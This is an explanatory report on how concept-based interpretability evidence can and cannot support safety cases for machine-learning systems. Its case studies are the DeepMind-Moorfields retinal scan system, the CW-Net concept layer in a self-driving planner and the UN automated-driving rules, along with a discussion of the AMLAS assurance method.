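Testing concepts that many signs share might reduce the number of examples needed of a rare sign, but not when the feature that decides the class is just as rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test set has 3,000 different signs with each of the features white, red border and triangle, but only 100 Roadwork signs, and that the classifier makes no errors. If it recognises these three features equally well on every kind of sign, the upper limit on the error rate for each is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The construction site symbol appears only on the 100 Roadwork signs, so its limit is 3 per cent.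 The four limits add up to 3.3 per cent, while testing the Roadwork class directly on the same 100 signs gives 3 per cent. Concepts might help more with a rare speed limit sign made up of common digits.

Another approach is to start with some confidence in the classifier before the final test. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a limited prior belief with test results and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to reach 95 per cent belief that it is at most *p*. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and just above *p* if not. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's belief is

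θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and *p* at 1 in 1,000, the number of signs needed depends strongly on the prior belief:

| Prior belief θ | Signs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,700 |
| 50% | About 3,300 |
| 80% | About 1,700 |
| 90% | About 830 |

Concept evidence could therefore cut the testing to well under a third, but only if it justified 90 per cent confidence in a very low failure rate. Nobody has shown how to derive that level of confidence from concept scores. Zhao and colleagues show how to derive confidence from formal proofs that small changes to an image do not alter its class, but they call linking most other development work to error rates an open challenge. They also propose measuring interpretability as the share of cases, weighted by how often they occur, in which the model's explanation agrees with a human's, but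 they treat it as a separate property that does not count towards their reliability claim.

Developers who wanted to use concept evidence in this way would have to defend the assumptions that the concept outputs respond to the features they are named after and that the list includes every feature that distinguishes classes that are dangerous to confuse. They must also have measured how often concept errors occur together. Zhao and colleagues' method also requires independent trials, a fixed network and unchanging conditions of use. If the developers retrain the concept predictor or take the car to a country with different signs, they can no longer assume that the earlier trials count.

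## Eye scans: a tissue map between the scan and the diagnosis

Retraining part of a classifier can make some of the earlier evidence about it inapplicable. The AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that limits this problem unusually well. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. When the team moved to a different make of scanner, they retrained only the first network. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system and its tests.

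### From scan to map to referral

The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina. Clinicians use the scans to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist. Cases are most urgent when new blood vessels grow from the layer beneath the retina, because patients can lose their sight if they wait.

The segmentation network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes. These include healthy tissue, signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and image faults such as a gap left by a blink. The classification network receives only the resulting tissue map. It recommends one of four referrals (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and gives a probability for each of ten diagnostic labels.

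| Network | Training scans | What experts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 877 | Tissues drawn by hand on about 3 of the 128 slices in each scan |
| Classification | 14,884, from 7,621 patients | Diagnoses and referrals, from clinical records and a review of the scans |

The hand drawing took about as much work as drawing 21 complete scans. The segmentation network then produced the maps for all 14,884 scans, so the classification network learned only from automatic maps. This corresponds to sequential training in a CBM, with hard concepts because each point on the map has a single tissue label.

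The map holds far more information than a list of concepts. The classification network takes about 4.5 million labelled points as input, so nobody can check every possible map the way an engineer could check all 43 codes of the roadwork sign model.

The team trained five copies of each network. Every classification network processes all five maps, and the system averages the 25 outputs. The maps agree in clear parts of a scan but can label the same tissue differently where the image is ambiguous.

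### Results against eight experts

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 patients who were not in the training data. They determined the correct referral from each patient's full records, including what doctors learned after the first visit. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same cases twice, first from the scan alone and later with a photograph of the retina and clinical notes.

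The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5 per cent of patients. Using only the scan, the two best specialists were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 per cent, close enough to the system's result that the difference could be due to chance. The other six experts did significantly worse than the system. With the extra information, five experts came close to the system's result and three remained significantly worse.

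Some errors could do more harm than others. None of the 252 patients who needed an urgent referral received "observation only", which would have been the most dangerous mistake. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, this supports an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent on the rate of that mistake among urgent patients. The team also gave each type of error penalty points. For an urgent patient, the points roughly matched the weeks of treatment delay, up to 100 for someone the clinic would never call back. The system's average penalty was lower than any expert's. This score is more informative about harm than a count of wrong concepts, although it relies on the judgement of the clinicians who set the points.

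For comparison, the team trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, without a tissue map. Its error rate was also 5.5 per cent. As with the knee X-rays, the readable layer did not change accuracy.

The test used stored scans from a single hospital organisation, though one with 32 sites. De Fauw and colleagues left out scans too poor to read and conditions with fewer than ten cases, so the results give little evidence of how well the system handles either.

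### A different scanner

The original scans came from a Topcon machine. When the team ran the system on Heidelberg Spectralis scans from 116 patients, it chose the wrong referral for 46.6 per cent of them. The Spectralis shows some structures more sharply, and the segmentation network mislabelled these as extra layers of retina.

The team then collected 152 hand-segmented Spectralis scans. They gave the segmentation network a separate input stage for each type of scanner and retrained it on scans from both. They did not change the classification network. They also ran a small feasibility study on a third machine, the Zeiss Cirrus, retraining with only six hand-segmented scans.

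| Scanner | Scans tested | Wrong referrals before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 997 | 5.5 | Not applicable |
| Heidelberg Spectralis | 116 | 46.6 | 3.4 |
| Zeiss Cirrus | 61 | 16.4 | 9.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that a readable layer can divide a safety argument into parts. The team could see from the maps where the fault lay, and repairing that part restored the whole system. The classification network, trained on nearly 15,000 scans, worked on the Spectralis without any new training scans labelled with a referral. A network without a map would have needed full retraining, although De Fauw and colleagues did not measure how much data that would take.

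The experiment is also evidence against concept leakage through typical mistakes in the map. A retrained segmentation network would probably make different mistakes, so a classification network that relied on the old ones should have done worse. The evidence is not conclusive, because the retrained network was also trained on the original 877 scans and may still make some of the same mistakes.

But the developers still needed the new test. The same classification network was part of a system with a 5.5 per cent error rate on one scanner and 46.6 per cent on another, so its earlier results held only for maps of similar quality. The map reduced the need for training labels, but the team still needed patients with confirmed outcomes to test the combination. With 4 errors in 116 cases, the true error rate on the Spectralis could be as high as just under 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

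A correct referral does not prove that the map is correct, because some errors in the map leave the referral unchanged. De Fauw and colleagues show example slices of the maps but give no score for how closely the maps match the hand-drawn ones. The examples come from 224 scans that the team also used to choose the network's settings, so a score on those scans would probably be somewhat too high.

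The map can also omit something that matters. It allows one label per point and has no class for some features. De Fauw and colleagues say it might need more detail for other diseases, such as glaucoma. A CBM with a missing concept has the same weakness.

Disagreement among the five maps might serve as a runtime monitor. On a Spectralis scan, the original networks produced five very different maps, so an attentive user would have noticed that something was wrong. De Fauw and colleagues suggest using such disagreement for automatic quality control, but they do not report what share of wrong referrals it would catch.

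### What an assessor would still ask

Two safety analyses from the University of York used this system as their example. Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, used GSN to write out the argument that the DeepMind study had left implicit. They found a pattern that could apply to other medical systems. A claim about performance means little until the developers state the clinical setting, the benchmark, the type of model, and the training, validation and test data. An assessor can then challenge each item, for example by asking whether eight experts from one hospital are a fair benchmark.

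Writing the argument out also makes its weaker steps easier to find. One claim in the tree is that the segmentation network produces maps that do not depend on the scanner. The evidence is that, on Topcon and Spectralis scans, the whole system would rank a random urgent patient above a random non-urgent one more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure measures referrals, so it supports the claim about maps only indirectly. The Cirrus results count against the claim more directly. The maps were reliable enough only on scanners that the segmentation network was trained on, and six training scans were apparently too few.

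Picardi and Habli also claim that clinicians can readily view the map. They marked this claim with a small diamond, the GSN symbol for a claim that still needs support, because nobody had shown that viewing the map was effective. They note that the transparency does not extend beyond the map to the classification network, and that their argument does not directly address patient safety. The argument also leaves open whether matching human experts is good enough.

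### Is the map "by definition faithful"?

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, took up the part about transparency. Their GSN pattern starts from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and divides it into three:

- The method is right, meaning that it explains the correct thing and is faithful to what the model does.
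- The context is right, meaning that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, meaning that those people can understand and use it.

For the eye system, they argue that clinicians in the clinic receive the tissue map with each diagnosis, and that going from tissue to diagnosis resembles how clinicians already work. They accept that neither network is itself interpreted, but still call the method "by definition faithful" because the explanation is the system's logic itself.

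This is true of the information's path, as in any CBM, because the diagnosis has to come from the map. However, the path does not show how the classification network uses the map. The network might diagnose a leaking vessel from the fluid around it, as a clinician would, or from some harmless difference in the surrounding layers that often accompanied leaks in the training data. The clinician would see the same map in both cases. Developers could investigate by erasing the fluid from a map and running the network again. De Fauw and colleagues do not report this test.

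A faithful map can also be wrong about the patient. The maps of the Spectralis scans accurately recorded what the system used, but they showed layers of retina that did not exist. A clinician who notices the false layers has a reason to reject the referral, but Ward and Habli offer no evidence on whether clinicians notice them. They support the claim about format by noting that the map resembles clinical practice, although they also cite research showing that even highly faithful explanations can mislead people.

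### Explanations as one kind of evidence

Jia, McDermid and colleagues built a fuller argument for a different medical system in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021). Their network uses 25 items of patient data, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, to predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean having to put it back urgently, while waiting too long raises the risk of pneumonia.

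They organised the argument by stage of development: data, choice of model, training and testing. Explanations support particular claims within it. For instance, the patient's level of sedation ranked first among the inputs, while ethnicity and gender had almost no weight. This ranking matched clinicians' views and the medical literature, which supports a claim that the model relies on medically sensible factors.

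To support the claim that the model is robust, Jia and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, at least five inputs had to change. They mark the claim as unfinished because one patient is not enough evidence.

The researchers chose a neural network over logistic regression, a simpler method whose workings people can inspect, and explained the network afterwards. The network scored 0.923 and logistic regression scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The eye system did not have to trade inspectability for accuracy, because its accuracy was the same with and without the tissue map.

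Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. Developers also need performance results, ordinary software checks and often clinical trials. An explanation describes what a model does, and a clinician has to judge whether that is medically right. For images, Jia and colleagues suggest that concept methods such as TCAV may be more useful than saliency maps, whose highlighted regions may not match anything a clinician would name.

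### What optometrists did with the map

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (2024), Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues used outputs from the DeepMind and Moorfields system to test whether clinicians can make that judgement. Thirty Moorfields optometrists each diagnosed 30 cases, all with an OCT scan, a retinal photograph and basic clinical details. They saw no AI output for ten cases, the AI's diagnosis for another ten, and both the diagnosis and the tissue map for the remaining ten. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided.

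Without AI, the optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 242 of 300 answers, or 81 per cent. Their results with AI were worse:

| Optometrists' correct answers | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and map |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| When the AI was right | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| When the AI was wrong | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

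The last row matters most for oversight. With the map, the optometrists gave the correct diagnosis in five more of the 90 answers where the AI was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of their errors in these cases repeated the AI's diagnosis (58 of 65 without the map and 53 of 60 with it). The map also led them away from correct AI diagnoses, yet they reported more trust in the AI when they saw the map.

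Two cases account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost when the AI was right. In one, the AI correctly called an eye normal, but the map marked small patches of membrane on the retina's surface, and seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In the other, the AI correctly diagnosed dry macular degeneration, but the map marked possible fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form, which needs urgent treatment.

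These cases show the limits of Ward and Habli's claim. The map contained marks that pointed to one diagnosis, but the system gave another, and nothing on the screen explained why the classification network had given those marks so little weight. The optometrists also saw an average of the five maps, which was not exactly what any classification network had used, because each network processes the five maps separately.

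The study is weaker evidence that maps do harm in general. Each format was tested on a different set of ten cases. The researchers matched the sets for diagnosis and difficulty, but some of the difference between formats may still come from the cases. The AI was also wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic. Carmichael and colleagues suspect that the reference diagnosis was sometimes wrong too, so a few answers marked wrong may have been right. When they left out three cases of surface membrane, the difference between having no AI and seeing the AI diagnosis alone was no longer significant.

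Even so, on this evidence a safety case could not cite the map as a safeguard against wrong referrals. The claim that Picardi and Habli left unfinished now has a defeater, at least for this way of displaying the map. Developers could try another display, such as one that shows which tissues changed the diagnosis, but they would have to test it with clinicians and count both the AI errors the clinicians catch and the correct diagnoses they abandon.

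### From stored scans towards the clinic

The system has since moved beyond stored scans. HERMES, a British trial, compared standard referral from high-street optometrists to hospitals with referral through a digital link. *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators* names the Moorfields-DeepMind algorithm as the AI in a linked diagnostic accuracy study. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025) reports the trial's results.

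HERMES randomly assigned optometry practices to one of two referral routes, so the randomised comparison tests the digital link. The AI study separately assessed accuracy on new patients. That supports the performance claim better than a test on old scans would, but it doesn't show that the AI is in routine use or that clinicians catch more errors when they see the map.

Carmichael and colleagues note that in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved another system, which detects diabetic eye disease autonomously. Carter (2026), in *AI-OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial*, reports a benefit from an AI system that, like the Moorfields one, uses OCT scans. But researchers cited in Eye News' *AI can identify treatment gaps for patients with macular disease study shows* say that current devices for monitoring the treatment of macular disease are approved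 only to support decisions. A clinician therefore remains responsible for catching the AI's mistakes, which the optometrists in Carmichael and colleagues' study mostly failed to do, with or without a tissue map.

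## A self-driving test car that showed its concepts to the driver

A safety driver in a self-driving test car checks an AI's decisions, much as the optometrists checked the AI's diagnoses, but has only seconds to do it. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024), working at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, added a concept layer to a trained motion planner and called the resulting network CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. They ran it on a real car on closed courses and showed the concept scores to the driver.

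### A concept layer inside a motion planner

A motion planner chooses the car's path using a description of the surroundings that other software builds from sensor data. CW-Net therefore classifies driving situations rather than raw images, using concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". If the perception software misreads a camera image, the concept layer can't check the image because it doesn't receive it.

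The wrapped planner has three parts:

1. The original network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. It supplies an internal representation *z* of the situation.
2. A concept classifier *g* turns *z* into a score for each concept. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, its training data contained 130 million labelled scenes.
3. A new reward layer *f* scores the possible paths. It sees only the concept scores, and the researchers trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

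A path's score is therefore *f*(*g*(*z*)), the same form as in a CBM. The guarantee that decisions pass through the concepts applies only to this wrapped planner, because the original planner's last stage never receives the concepts. A carmaker who wants to cite the concept readings has to put the wrapped version in the car.

That substitution cost little in driving performance. Kenny and colleagues found that driving scores changed by less than 1 per cent. The concepts themselves were much less accurate:

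| | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts overall | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Cyclist concept | – | 0 (rounded) | 42 |

With these overall figures, a typical concept has more than three false reports for every true one. The preprint's figures do not support MIT News's claim that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings.

The cyclist result is worse than it looks from recall alone. A classifier that reported a cyclist at random in 42 per cent of scenes would also find 42 per cent of the cyclists. If cyclists were rare, its precision would be close to zero. Developers who saw the recall and precision figures before the road tests had reason to ask whether the planner's network held any usable information about cyclists.

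### Three unexpected stops

In one test, the car stopped near parked cars. The researchers used a variant here in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner without feeding its scores into the decision. The explanation was therefore post-hoc concept analysis, with no guarantee that the planner used the concepts.

In another case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. Tomov (2026) recounts in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed a high score for a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

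The third event involved a cyclist. The car stopped every time, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. When the driver noticed this, they became more careful around the cyclist.

Later analysis showed the caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not configured to take cyclists as an input, according to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate rule-based system braked each time.

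### A skill the planner did not have

A safety case for this car might include the claims that the car stops for cyclists and that the planner takes cyclists into account. The stops on the track are evidence for the first claim but not the second, because the car would have stopped whether or not the planner had responded.

The mistake matters when a safety case counts the planner and the backup as two layers of protection. Suppose its writers assume that each fails to respond to 1 cyclist in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. Both would then fail for 1 cyclist in a million. But if the planner never responds to cyclists, the car depends on the backup alone and fails for 1 in 1,000. Even 3,000 stops without a failure would only support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the whole car's failure rate, and they would not show which system had stopped the car.

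A team that trusted such a planner might also decide it didn't need the backup. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the crash in Tempe, though for other reasons.

The low cyclist score gave the researchers a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim about the planner was false. One well-investigated case in which the planner ignores a cyclist is enough to defeat the general claim that it takes cyclists into account. A high score would have been much weaker evidence for that claim, since the reward layer might give the cyclist concept little weight, or the score might respond to something that often appears near cyclists.

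Other methods can also find this kind of fault. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that Motional used to run experimental planners, including CW-Net, on its cars. The software takes a rough path from the planner and computes a safer one that the car can physically follow. In one setting, it makes the car stay behind anything predicted to cross its path.

They replayed 1,602 recorded driving scenes in simulation with a planner that had learned from human driving. When Lab2Car followed the planner's path and ignored obstacles, the car had an average of 0.057 front collisions per scene. When Lab2Car kept the car behind other road users, the average fell to 0.010. Both runs used the same planner, so a tester who saw only the lower figure would have credited the planner for avoiding collisions that Lab2Car prevented.

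Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's path with the final one and replaying the scene to reveal what the software hides. On a private track, the same planner twice failed to stop for a vehicle ahead while Lab2Car was set to ignore other road users, and the safety driver had to take over. A replay confirmed that the planner's path would have caused a collision and that the stay-behind setting would have prevented it.

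The same comparison could have exposed the cyclist problem without any concepts, whichever system braked. It would probably also have been more conclusive, because a path that runs into a cyclist is easy to interpret. But the concept display raised the doubt while the car was still driving, and it pointed to what the planner was missing.

### Faithful to the planner, false about the road

A concept reading can be faithful to the model and still wrong about the world, as with the false layers of retina in the tissue maps. In the cone test, the display faithfully showed the stopped-vehicle score that the planner acted on, but no vehicle was there.

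The cyclist score was false about the road as well, since there was a cyclist in front of the car. Both readings helped precisely because the driver could look at the road and see that they were wrong. A display that took its cyclist score from the perception software would have been right about the cyclist and would have hidden the fault:

| Reading | True of the road? | Faithful to the planner? |
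|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle, with none ahead | No | Yes |
| Cyclist below 1 per cent, with a cyclist ahead | No | Yes |
| Cyclist score copied from the perception software (invented case) | Yes | No |

An assessor therefore has to know which claim a reading is meant to support. If the claim is about what the planner bases its decisions on, a more accurate display can be worse evidence if its accuracy comes from outside the planner.

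The concept layer's explanations are also faithful only to the planner's decisions. In the cyclist test, the braking came from a system that the concept layer does not explain. This contradicts Tomov's claim that when the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the concept system can name it.

Tomov attributes the false stopped vehicle to the planner's past training data. But the error could instead have started in the concept classifier that the researchers added, since the reward layer acts on the scores it receives even when they are wrong. Running the original planner through the same scene would help to identify the source. Setting the stopped-vehicle score to zero and recomputing the path would show whether that score caused the stop.

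*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, a follow-up from November 2026, makes this kind of intervention part of the method. It addresses a gap in CW-Net, whose design guarantees that the concept scores together determine the decision, but not that each named concept has an effect. The new method also wraps a frozen network, but adds three training criteria for the link between concepts and outputs: necessity, sufficiency and independence. During training, it changes the representation of one concept and compares the output before and after. A separate procedure then measures the effects, so that the model used in training is not also used to evaluate the result. The paper's claims cover only how concepts affect the output inside the model, not whether a concept score matches what is on the road.

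### Good driving from poor concepts

The planner drove almost as well as before when its reward layer received only concept scores, even though most of the reports those scores produced were false. This is odd, and concept leakage is a likely explanation.

For example, the reward layer might choose the wider of two paths past a parked car because "close to vehicle" scores 0.62 on one path and 0.58 on the other, although a driver would read both scores as "about 60 per cent".

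The driving test might also have contained few scenes in which a wrong concept mattered. Developers could switch to hard concepts and measure the driving again, and a large drop in performance would point to leakage. If there is leakage, a low cyclist score would not prove that the planner lacked information about the cyclist, because that information could reach the reward layer through another concept's score.

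### Trusting a reading without a follow-up

The researchers could investigate the cyclist test afterwards. A driver in traffic cannot, and has to decide how much one reading is worth.

Suppose a long record of successful stops has made someone 90 per cent sure that the planner takes cyclists into account. If it does, and the cyclist concept works as well as the overall figures, the concept will still miss a real cyclist 23 per cent of the time. In the planner that Kenny and colleagues tested, it missed 58 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a single miss lowers the person's confidence to

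0.9 × 0.23 / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.58) ≈ 0.78.

That is a reason to investigate, but not enough to reject the claim. A score below 1 per cent is probably stronger evidence than an ordinary miss. Repeating the test with the same cyclist on the same track adds less evidence than it seems to, because whatever caused the first low score is likely to cause another.

The low precision creates a different problem. If most reports of a concept are false, drivers who check the reports against the road will soon learn to ignore them, and drivers who believe them may brake or take over unnecessarily.

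A runtime monitor could make part of the comparison, since the perception system had detected the cyclist and the monitor could have flagged the conflict between that detection and the planner's low score. But for a concept with 77 per cent recall, the monitor would raise an alarm on 23 per cent of real instances even if the planner handled them all correctly. CW-Net's readings are currently better suited to helping engineers choose what to investigate than to controlling a car as it drives.

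### What people learned from the explanations

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief about why the car had stopped. CW-Net's explanations made that belief less convincing. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

But this measures changes of opinion when the driver was wrong. Kenny and colleagues also describe a fourth event, which they left out of the main three, in which CW-Net's explanation was wrong but still swayed the participants. Counting only movement away from the driver's belief does not distinguish people who have understood the planner from people who believe whatever is on the screen. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include events in which the driver is right and the explanation wrong, and count both kinds of mistake, as the study of optometrists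 did.

The online participants did not have to drive, so their ratings do not show whether a driver can read the scores while watching the road or would take over in time.

The version published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026 includes different human studies. The Rundown reports that one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including in surprising events. Being able to predict the car's behaviour is closer to what a safety driver needs than agreement with a belief.

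However, a person was driving the car in the larger study's public-road recordings. The concepts could not have caused the car's movements in those recordings, so better predictions may partly reflect useful information about the traffic rather than insight into the planner's decisions.

According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of situations with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in a production car must not distract drivers. No independent group appears to have repeated the road tests, and there is no evidence yet on whether the explanations prevent crashes.

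## What standards and regulators ask of such evidence

The law in many countries will soon require makers of self-driving cars to present a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules require manufacturers to argue that their system is safe but leave them considerable freedom to choose the evidence. A manufacturer could therefore include evidence from a concept layer, but would have to persuade an authority that it matters.

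### The UN rules for automated driving

The forum adopted two texts that share a technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The EU, Japan and South Korea use regulations of this kind. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

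As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no car can have an approval under it. Member countries have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both texts cover systems that do all of the driving under stated conditions, even if a person must take over when prompted. The construction zone assistant would probably fall within their scope if drivers could take their eyes off the road while using it. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, lists the main duties: a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after the cars go on sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on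 roads. According to meeting records published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Under this approach, a manufacturer could cite its concept list to support the specification claim, concept recall to add detail to the performance claim, or a rule-checking monitor to support the operation claim. None of this evidence could replace the driving tests or the comparison with a human driver.

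That comparison is disputed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, supports the global text but objects that its human-driver standard has no objective measurement criteria. This gap also affects concept requirements, such as the recall thresholds that Costa de Araujo and colleagues left open for their Roadwork sign. If nobody knows how often a careful driver overlooks such a sign, developers cannot use the human-driver standard to set a threshold for the sign, let alone for its symbol.

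The Alliance also argues that the safety case duties go beyond US vehicle standards, under which manufacturers certify their own cars against objective requirements. It says process rules depend on the judgement of whoever applies them and do not set a minimum level of safety. Concept evidence is especially open to this criticism, because two reasonable tests of the same concepts can rank models in opposite orders.

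NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sought comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Comments are due to close in July 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The EU already has approval procedures for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

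### Auditing a model that nobody can read

An authority reviewing a safety case needs people who can judge the evidence. UNECE's *Proposal to establish an informal working group* warned that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how machine learning is developed. The resulting group is now drafting a reference document, and a formal version is due in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft lists risks at each stage of development and draws on practices from ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

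ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function that is not good enough for the situation, even when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) summarises the subject of ISO/PAS 8800 as unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. A missed construction site symbol is an inadequate output, so concept recall in different conditions could support the performance claim. The developers would still have to estimate how often each condition occurs and what the car does after a miss.

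Some regulators are considering rules for systems that are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Japan raised the subject of end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's paper, Japan is concerned that people have limited insight into how such a model decides, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, and then consider amendments.

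Concept evidence addresses these concerns best when it supports the oversight claim, which includes investigating failures. But a concept log could not replace records from the whole car, because another of the car's systems may have acted, as in CW-Net's cyclist test.

The Netherlands has proposed a different approach, based on a company's procedures for data, model development, testing and updates. It would not require AI tests for individual products or new approval each time a model changes. An auditor might then check whether a company has a sound procedure for testing concepts without judging the concept scores of a particular car.

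This choice matters when a model is retrained. Under another UN draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version that developers must validate, verify and assess again. Separate concept networks, like those of Heidemann and colleagues, could reduce this work, but developers would still have to test the combined system, as the eye-scan team did for each new scanner.

Concept outputs might also help with monitoring after sale. The European Commission has tested possible safety indicators on driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer could count how often a sign classifier breaks its concept rules, but would need similar evidence that more broken rules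 mean more danger before using that count as a safety indicator.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The UN rules require a safety case, but developers also need a method for building the part about machine learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe one from the University of York called AMLAS. It has six stages, each with its own GSN pattern. AMLAS is not law, but it has informed guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. Concept evidence could enter at most stages:

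| Stage | What developers do | Possible concept evidence | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role, surroundings and safety requirements | None directly | Hazard analysis of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the safety requirements into measurable targets | Concept list and recall targets (specification claim) | Proof that the targets are strict enough |
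| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts of images for each concept (performance claim) | Images from the conditions of use |
| 4. Learning | Justify the choice of model and training | Leakage tests (intended-features claim) | Class accuracy |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently and prove properties where possible | Tests with covered features and unusual combinations (intended-features claim) | Tests of the final class |
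| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the system and monitor it | Rule checks and concept logs (operation and oversight claims) | Tests of the whole system |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop sign detector, for which scoping produces three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1 per cent per frame, and the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

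The second stage turns these into a target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines recall, precision and positional accuracy. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold. For example, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs, places them correctly and never reports a false one would score about 0.90, but fail the requirement to find signs in 95 per cent of frames. Concept targets need the same check, because a high average could hide poor recall of the feature that matters.

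In the example, the model must also meet its target across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. Covering all of them for the 43 classes of the German benchmark would take 74,304 kinds of image, although some combinations would not occur in practice. Concepts that many signs share might help developers decide where to collect more images, but developers could not assume that a model that learned a shape from one sign in fog would recognise it on every other sign in fog.

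In the data stage of the example, the box drawn around a stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. This rule suits a detector that has to locate the sign, but concept labels that record only visible features would need a separate rule.

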